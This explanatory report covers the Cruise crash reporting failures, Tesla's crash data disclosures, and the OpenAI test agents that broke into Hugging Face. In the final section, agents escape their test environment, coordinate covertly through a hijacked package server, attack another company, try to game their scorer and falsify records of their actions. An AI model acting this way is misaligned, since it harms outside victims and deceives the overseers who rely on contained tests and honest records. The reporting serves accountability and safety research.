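An hour later, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA's standing order on automated-vehicle crashes requires within one day. The form requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative left out everything the car did after its first stop. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the draft and sent it to Fenrick, Rubenstein and the communications director for approval. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" before filing, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later said they thought they had to describe only the collision itself,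 which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, including on the woman's condition, and concluded there were none. No lawyer reviewed the report, which repeated the first report's narrative. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a crash report until November 3, after General Motors had urged it to.

NHTSA therefore already had a video contradicting Cruise's first report when the report arrived. On October 13 an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video. Three days later NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. According to NHTSA's consent order of September 2024, Cruise reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four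 of them. All four reports were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

### The DMV: a disputed showing

Before the DMV meeting, Cruise's head of government affairs, David Estrada, emailed the department's director a summary of the crash that did not mention the dragging. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters (2023), a California news organization, that it had shown the complete video several times. The Highway Patrol, whose officers also attended, supported the DMV's account.

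Of the Cruise participants whose recollections Quinn Emanuel reported, most said Wood had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. At a later meeting, a DMV official asked for the nine-camera video the department had seen before, but that could have been one of the shorter clips, which also had nine views. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full video and that connection problems might well have hidden the end of it.

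Some Cruise employees realized that the DMV had missed the dragging. Colleagues told the lawyers, mostly secondhand, that people at the meeting were relieved, and one recalled a remark that "we dodged a bullet". Nobody called the DMV to correct its understanding.

The DMV's only written account of the crash from Cruise was Estrada's e-mail. The department's collision form has space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. This car had a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. Under that interpretation, a company had to give the DMV less information about a crash once its cars had moved from testing to carrying paying passengers.

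On October 10 the DMV asked for a full recording, starting 60 seconds before the collision. It later wrote that it had learned of the second movement only through "discussion with another government agency". Its spokesperson told CalMatters that the agency was NHTSA. The DMV did not date that conversation, but its request suggests that the two agencies had spoken by October 10.

Cruise first showed the DMV a different recording, about nine minutes long, without the front camera angles that most clearly showed the impact and the second movement. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day, October 13. At the next meeting, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

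### The Public Utilities Commission and the press

Jose Alvarado of Cruise phoned Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the Public Utilities Commission, on October 3. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), Kong stated under penalty of perjury that Alvarado told her the car had stopped immediately and that he did not offer her a video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered one and she had declined. An internal comment by Raman on October 10, before the dispute began, supports Alvarado's claim that he offered the video.

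On October 5, the commission asked Cruise for the video and other information, with a two-week deadline. On October 11, DMV staff told Kong and her colleagues that they were trying to get a longer video than the one Cruise had shown them. Cruise sent the commission the full video on the day of the deadline. In its written answer, Cruise said that the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", a regulatory term for a safe stop, by pulling out of its lane, but did not say that the woman was underneath the car.

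Cruise gave reporters its least accurate account. Its communications staff had prepared a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They did not know the statement was false when they wrote it. But they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon of October 3, after senior managers had learned that the car dragged her and had decided not to revise the statement. They also showed news organizations a video that ended before the dragging.

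On October 6 Forbes reported that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Its source was Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, who may have known because city departments had watched the full video three days earlier. So the main fact missing from the DMV's briefing was public four days before the DMV asked for the longer video.

### How comparing accounts exposes an omission

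When a company reports one event to several authorities, it produces several accounts. An account that ends too early can seem complete to the officials who receive it, since everything in it may be true. The omission becomes obvious if officials compare the accounts, but otherwise it may go unnoticed even though one agency has the evidence in its files.

Comparing notes helps officials only if they received different accounts. Here the accounts differed because Wood's connection failed in some meetings but not others, and because NHTSA received a file that the DMV did not. If Cruise had given every authority the same incomplete summary and no video, officials could have compared notes without finding anything wrong.

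Sending copies of one report to several agencies does little to expose omissions, because each copy leaves out whatever the original left out. The Public Utilities Commission already required driverless taxi companies to send it every report they owed the DMV. Copies do help an agency that would otherwise receive nothing. In its settlement with the commission, Cruise agreed to send collision reports to both the commission and NHTSA for crashes in California, according to Claims Journal (2024).

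Separate briefings are more useful for finding omissions, especially if at least one agency also gets the original recording. NHTSA requested the video on October 3 instead of relying on Cruise's description. Without that request, the agency might have had nothing to tell the DMV.

Even so, the DMV took about a week to ask for the longer video of a crash that had made national news. Officials have less reason to discuss a minor crash, so an omission in a routine report could go unnoticed for much longer. Officials could catch an AI developer's omission in the same way if they are able to share the reports they receive. The developer might owe reports on the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, or might report it to the EU but not to the US government.

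### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would send the video to NHTSA while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV, and noted that showing the video to the city made the agencies more likely to discuss the dragging.

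This is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but it does not explain why employees who knew that NHTSA and the DMV might not have seen the end of the video said nothing more about it. They could have taken advantage of the situation without having planned it.

The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a Stanford law blog, noted that the document review was still under way when the report came out and that some employees had been unavailable, partly because of layoffs.

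In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for more serious misconduct. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the charge as giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The charge concerned the written report. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging in the video played at their meeting with Cruise, so the case did not depend on Cruise having schemed to hide it there.

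Cruise made this admission in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets conditions. No court tested the evidence of intent, and a company may accept such an agreement partly to avoid a trial. Still, Cruise admitted to more than the lawyers it hired had found. Two of the people who received the draft of the first report knew about the dragging, which gives the prosecutors' account some support.

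State regulators did not have to determine whether Cruise intended to mislead them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by omitting essential facts, even without intending to mislead. NHTSA could likewise penalize a company for an incomplete crash report regardless of the reason, as it had penalized Honda for failing to report claims.

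The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The Public Utilities Commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise also agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and, under its three-year agreement with prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine.

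## Tesla: crash data that mostly the carmaker holds

In the Cruise case, NHTSA could check the company's report against a video it had received the same day. With Tesla, the agency often has less evidence. Tesla's cars automatically record data about serious crashes and send it to the company over a network. NHTSA usually sees this data, called telematics, only if Tesla shares it.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed many crash reports months late. The same month, a Miami jury ordered the company to pay $243 million over a fatal crash. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers for years that it did not have a key recording, although its servers had received the recording within minutes of the crash.

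### The Standing General Order

The quarterly early-warning reports that Honda and Fiat Chrysler mishandled are of little use for studying automated driving, because they depend on someone claiming a defect and do not identify cars with driver assistance. In June 2021 NHTSA therefore issued *Standing General Order 2021-01*, which requires named companies to report individual crashes quickly, whether or not anyone claims a defect.

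The order covers driver assistance and automated driving. Driver assistance here means "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need an attentive human driver. Automated driving systems, such as those Cruise's taxis used, do all the driving themselves, at least in some conditions.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

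| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | within 5 days | within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | no report | within 5 days |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | no report | by the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller property damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | no report | by the 15th of the next month |

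Before the change, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* justify the change on the grounds that the agency's staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted the agency directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. The first reason is sensible, but the second is weaker because a company that wants to hide a crash will not contact the regulator about it.

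A carmaker's five-day deadline starts when it has "notice" of a crash. The order defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, customer complaints, lawsuits and news stories, whether or not the company has verified it. An unconfirmed allegation in a newspaper can therefore start the deadline, whereas California's deadline for AI developers starts on discovery of an incident. In May 2026 NHTSA kept this definition in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and stressed that it was "not limited to information received only from telematics".

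Even so, the company has nothing to report if the car cannot transmit data about a crash and nobody complains, sues or talks to a reporter.

### What a Tesla sends after a crash

After a crash, a Tesla sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on, as the engineer Philip Koopman explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The Miami trial provided more detail about a 2019 crash. According to Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles, the car took about three minutes to combine its camera video, the messages between its internal computers and its event data recorder's data into one file. It uploaded the file to Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy.

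A camera recording and a log of the driver's actions are much better evidence than a driver's memory. An investigator can use them to find out when a hazard came into view, whether the driver braked and what the software detected. No police officer or insurer can reconstruct all of this from a damaged car and a witness statement.

But Tesla does not receive such data from every crash, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), written at the end of the agency's main Autopilot investigation. A car can send the data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives the crash. For the most part, Tesla also receives data only from crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that adjusts the hood to protect a pedestrian.

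In NHTSA's national crash statistics for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. This figure doesn't measure how many crashes Tesla misses, because it covers all makes of car, airbags are not the only trigger, and Tesla can also learn of a crash from its customers. Many crashes without an airbag deployment would not be reportable under the General Order. But a car can send a cyclist to the hospital without setting off an airbag, and Tesla would have to report that crash to NHTSA if it learned of it.

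Telematics can also fail in the worst crashes, because a severe impact or a fire may destroy the equipment that sends the data. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), citing Koopman, says this has reportedly happened in multiple fatal crashes. Tesla's automatic records are therefore most complete for crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags but not to disable the antenna.

### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

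From June 2022 to April 2024, NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. The investigation, EA22-002, continued an earlier inquiry. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on.

The staff studied 446 of these crashes in detail, using onboard video, event data recorders and data logs. For the other 510, which Tesla had reported under the General Order, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some. Where video and logs were missing, the staff rated their confidence in each conclusion based on what data Tesla said it had.

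NHTSA staff excluded about half the crashes from the review. In some, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. The staff could not classify 131 others, including four fatal crashes. Of the 467 relevant crashes that remained, 211 involved the front of the Tesla hitting something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes of this type, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers.

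NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), lists the sources that reported the 467 crashes. Many crashes appear under more than one source.

| Source | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA from vehicle owners | 12 | 2 |
| Tesla | 259 | 11 |
| Early-warning reports of deaths and injuries | 10 | 3 |
| General Order reports or news stories | 421 | 9 |
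| Total without duplicates | 467 | 13 |

Owners' complaints, which were central to the Firestone investigation, accounted for fewer than 3 percent of these crashes. The early-warning system contained only three of the 13 fatal ones. The General Order gave NHTSA far more cases than it would otherwise have had. The table cannot show how complete the order's reports were, because it combines them with news stories and includes crashes from as early as 2018, before the order existed.

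NHTSA found that Tesla's telematics had missed some crashes that happened while Autopilot was on. It concluded that Tesla "is not aware of every crash involving Autopilot even for severe crashes", and that the system's true crash rate was therefore uncertain. It did not publish an estimate of how many crashes the telematics had missed.

### Why crash counts from different companies are not comparable

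In the first ten months of reporting, companies told NHTSA about 392 driver-assistance crashes. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported crashes, according to heise's *US authority investigates*.

These figures do not show that Autopilot is the most dangerous system. Tesla has the most such cars on American roads, and companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers filing claims. Streetsblog USA (2022) pointed out that Tesla's automatic data probably reached the agency much faster, which could distort the comparison.

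To see how large the distortion could be, suppose two companies' systems are equally safe, and each company's cars have 1,000 police-reported crashes over the same distance with the system on. For simplicity, the example counts only crashes that deploy an airbag, which NHTSA puts at 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The shares that each company learns of are invented.

| | Company A: automatic data | Company B: customer claims |
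|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment (18 percent) | 180 | 180 |
| Share the company learns of | 90 percent | one in six |
| Crashes reported to NHTSA | 162 | 30 |

Company A appears more than five times as dangerous as Company B. Even if B's system were twice as dangerous as A's, B would report only 60 crashes and still look much safer. A regulator that ranked companies by these counts would reward B for knowing less about its cars.

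The same numbers can also make Company A look safer than it is. If it compared its 162 known crashes with the 1,000 police-reported crashes that average drivers had over the same distance, it could advertise its system as six times safer than a human driver, even though the true crash rates were equal.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal accused Tesla of a similar mismatch in their June 2026 letter, which drew on a Reuters investigation. They wrote that Tesla had compared its own figures for crashes where airbags deployed with national figures for crashes where a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder accidents. Tesla also counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving software only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from the software ten seconds before a collision, the crash would be in NHTSA's data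 but not in Tesla's safety statistics.

NHTSA has itself overinterpreted Tesla's data. In an earlier Autopilot investigation, it calculated that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. But only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before the installation. An outside analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s*, concluded that the claim was not well founded.

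By 2024 the agency was more careful. It said telematics did not fully explain why Tesla's reports differed from other companies', and based its defect finding on what happened in individual crashes, such as how long a hazard had been visible. This is a better use of incomplete data, because drivers in 59 known cases had at least five seconds to react, regardless of how many crashes are missing. In May 2026 NHTSA refused to add mileage to the General Order, saying it had designed the order to flag crashes worth investigating, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

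Comparisons over time also have problems. NHTSA says some companies had reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes.

### The audit of Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened the audit on August 19, 2025, after its staff noticed that many of Tesla's reports described crashes from "several months or more" earlier, according to the agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch and the others gradually. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

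NHTSA staff could spot reports that seem late without outside evidence, because each report gives both the crash date and the filing date. A long gap raises suspicion, but to prove a violation, NHTSA must also know when Tesla received notice of the crash, and that information is in Tesla's systems.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated September 25, listed 123 suspect reports, about one in 19 of the driver-assistance crashes Tesla had reported by then. NHTSA sent a revised version on October 10. For each report, the agency asked for the date Tesla first received notice and an explanation of the delay. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021.

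The answers matter because the letters describe two kinds of failure. Some cars apparently had faulty communication modules. If a faulty module kept a car from sending its data, Tesla may have had no notice until it learned of the crash another way, so a report filed months later could have been on time. But NHTSA also understood that certain data sources had not been "identifying incidents as intended", and that Tesla was searching the older data for reportable crashes. If that data had been on Tesla's servers all along, the company had arguably received notice under the order's definition, even if no employee had looked at it.

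Honda paid a penalty after its software similarly failed to pass on claims already in its files. Tesla's position would be stronger if NHTSA accepted that a company has notice only when a person reads the data. That would be a bad interpretation to adopt, because companies could then delay their deadlines by not examining the data their cars send them.

Some of Tesla's own entries suggest that its automatic detection was incomplete. The form has a field for how the company learned of the crash. In some of the suspect reports, Tesla had entered sources such as "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "NTSB" (the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents). NHTSA asked what these meant. The last entry seems to mean that Tesla learned of at least one crash from the NTSB.

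NHTSA also suspected that Tesla had left out some crashes. In September it said it had received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on that might be missing from Tesla's reports. In October it asked how Tesla handled a complaint or lawsuit that its telematics did not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA knew about from an article in The Independent. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver, but the driver's condition does not affect whether a crash is reportable. Tesla may have had a valid reason not to report it, for instance if the system had been off for more than 30 seconds before the crash.

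Tesla sent its first answers on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", arguing that they revealed how its cars transmit data and how it identifies incidents. Competitors might learn something from this material, but it would also show whether Tesla's explanation for the late reports is true, which outsiders cannot judge without it.

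The audit was still open in January 2026, when Tesla complained that answering several NHTSA investigations at once was "unduly burdensome" and lowered the quality of its responses, according to Electrek (2026). The agency had not announced a penalty or a conclusion. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report filed 85 days late could cost Tesla about $2.4 million. The total for 123 such reports would exceed the legal maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

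### Benavides v. Tesla

The Miami lawsuit shows how hard it can be to get crash data from a company, even when a victim knows that Autopilot was involved in the crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He looked away to pick up a dropped phone, and the car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

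*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes the search for the recording, which Tesla calls a "collision snapshot". The car uploaded it immediately after the crash, and Tesla's server sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard practice.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

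Civil discovery did not produce the snapshot, because Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They then got advice from a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. When Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, he strongly objected that this could destroy the evidence. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching it on would start automatic processes, which could include software updates.

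After long negotiations, Tesla agreed to terms that let the hacker extract the data himself. That October, in a Starbucks near Miami's airport, he searched a forensic copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation, so Tesla could no longer deny having received the snapshot. The recovered images showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet.

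Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. He argued that Tesla would have wanted the jury to see the recording because it proved McGee had time to react. That argument has some force, since the recording does help Tesla's case against the driver, but the plaintiffs also used it to show that the car detected the obstacle and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

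Tesla's explanations are also hard to reconcile. One of its Autopilot engineers testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

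The jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In July 2026, while Tesla's appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from 快科技, another Chinese technology site. That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million.

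The General Order did not exist in 2019, so Tesla did not break it in this case. The plaintiffs succeeded because of circumstances that few regulators or victims can count on. The police had kept the computers, nobody had overwritten the file, and the lawyers found one of the few people who could read it. The hacker told the Post that Tesla had since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Other evidence may stay private because Tesla has settled several later cases, including a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a fatal collision with a fire truck in California.

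### Police reports and school-bus cameras

Tesla does not control police reports, so they can be used to check the crash data it submits. NHTSA says it reviews police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure that companies report what they should. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA does not say how many missing crashes it has found this way, or what share of crashes in police files also appear in companies' reports. That share, the match rate, would directly measure how complete the reports are. Statisticians can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many crashes are missing from both.

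Police reports are more useful for finding unreported crashes of driverless taxis than of cars with driver assistance. If a taxi has no driver, the police report of a crash usually leaves little doubt that the automated system was on. A Tesla has a person at the wheel, who may not mention Autopilot, may blame it falsely, or may be dead. The officer can establish that a crash happened and how badly it hurt people, but may need Tesla's data to find out whether the company had to report the crash.

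Privacy and secrecy rules make it harder to match the police reports held by state and local authorities with the full company reports held by NHTSA. The agency says federal law prevents it from giving states the personal and confidential business information in the company reports, so a state can compare its records only with the edited public version. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and Markey and Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly did so. NHTSA could do the matching itself, since it can also read the police files.

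Another kind of independent record came from school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, which filmed driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, passing stopped buses. Waymo's cars have their own cameras, but the buses' recordings did not depend on Waymo noticing the problem or disclosing it.

The General Order would not have revealed these incidents, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything has not had a reportable crash. In their letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require reports of traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. The agency had decided in May 2026 not to require reports of near-misses, because of the extra work for companies.

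NHTSA's concern about the workload is reasonable for near-misses in general, since a fleet might record thousands of ambiguous ones. It is less convincing for illegally passing a stopped school bus, which is a specific, recognizable event. Without a reporting rule, discovery depends on whether someone else has a camera in the right place. Austin's school buses had cameras, but most streets where these cars drive have no comparable record.

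## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a break-in found by its victim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules of their tests since May. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report even the break-in, because it was not serious enough. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

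### Warnings inside OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the break-in comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Agents in training try to attack the package server and start leaving notes for one another on it | nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
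| About May 26 | Agents use the server to reach the internet without permission | one internal team |
| June 27 | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server | incident responders |
| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet again | nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face |
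| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | the public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | the public |

The June 27 alert was the clearest early warning. Responders traced the network scans to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack, and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 it told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used, and the next day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

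OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although on-call staff had found it in June. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

This gap between staff and leaders could matter in California, where a company might argue that it "discovers" an incident only when someone senior understands it. OpenAI's on-call staff had most of the important facts two weeks before the break-in.

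### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the system linked several that together pointed to an intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

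The company first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2 instead, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines.

The log showed what the intruder had done but not whose model it was using. Hugging Face suggested that it was either a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards or an open model without restrictions. It did not mention that a developer might have lost control of its own models during a test. It reported the attack to law enforcement, the natural choice for what looked like a crime.

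### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's investigators found that agents had been storing stolen material, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at another company.

OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to replace those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had used them. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized what had happened. The reconstruction, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

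The July 19 alert came six days after the break-in ended, and only because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might eventually have traced the break-in from that alert without Hugging Face's help, but Hugging Face's records let the two companies confirm the link within a day.

OpenAI then promptly announced its role. But by then Hugging Face knew about the connection and had told the public about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret.

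### What victims can and cannot detect

The victim of an intrusion has its own logs, which the AI developer cannot edit or withhold. It also has strong reasons to investigate, because it must fix the vulnerability and find out whose data the intruder took. It may also have to disclose the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California requires this of hacked companies, but no similar rule requires AI developers to tell the public that they have lost control of a model.

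But victims tend to notice large attacks more easily than small ones. In May, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face access tokens that other people had accidentally exposed online. They created a repository on the site and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention this activity. An agent with a valid token can look much like an ordinary user, so a victim may have no reason to investigate.

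Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to detect an AI agent. But after the attack it improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. A small charity or a local government might never notice a similar intrusion, or might blame it on an ordinary criminal.

Some incidents have no outside victim. When agents took over OpenAI's package server in June and part of its research infrastructure in July, only OpenAI had the evidence.

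### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hugging Face's logs could not show why the agents attacked. OpenAI let in two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the question. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

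The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives three main findings:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.
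- In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of what they did. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It told METR that agents first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. These limits are sensible for studying the attack itself, but they leave out the message board's origins in May, the team that saw agents using it, and OpenAI's discovery of the link in July. The investigators started work a week before OpenAI's Black Hat talk, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by METR's Ajeya Cotra.

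The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behavior.

The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had previously called for investigations of root causes, including the role of particular training runs, and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

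These exclusions matter most for establishing what OpenAI knew. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell within the 18 days, but the investigators had agreed not to judge how staff handled them. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. So no independent party has publicly confirmed OpenAI's account of when its staff learned of the problem.

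OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

METR defended the arrangement by saying that early access for outsiders is very valuable and that OpenAI had been forthcoming. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to study more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

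Critics mostly blamed OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a transport accident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures.

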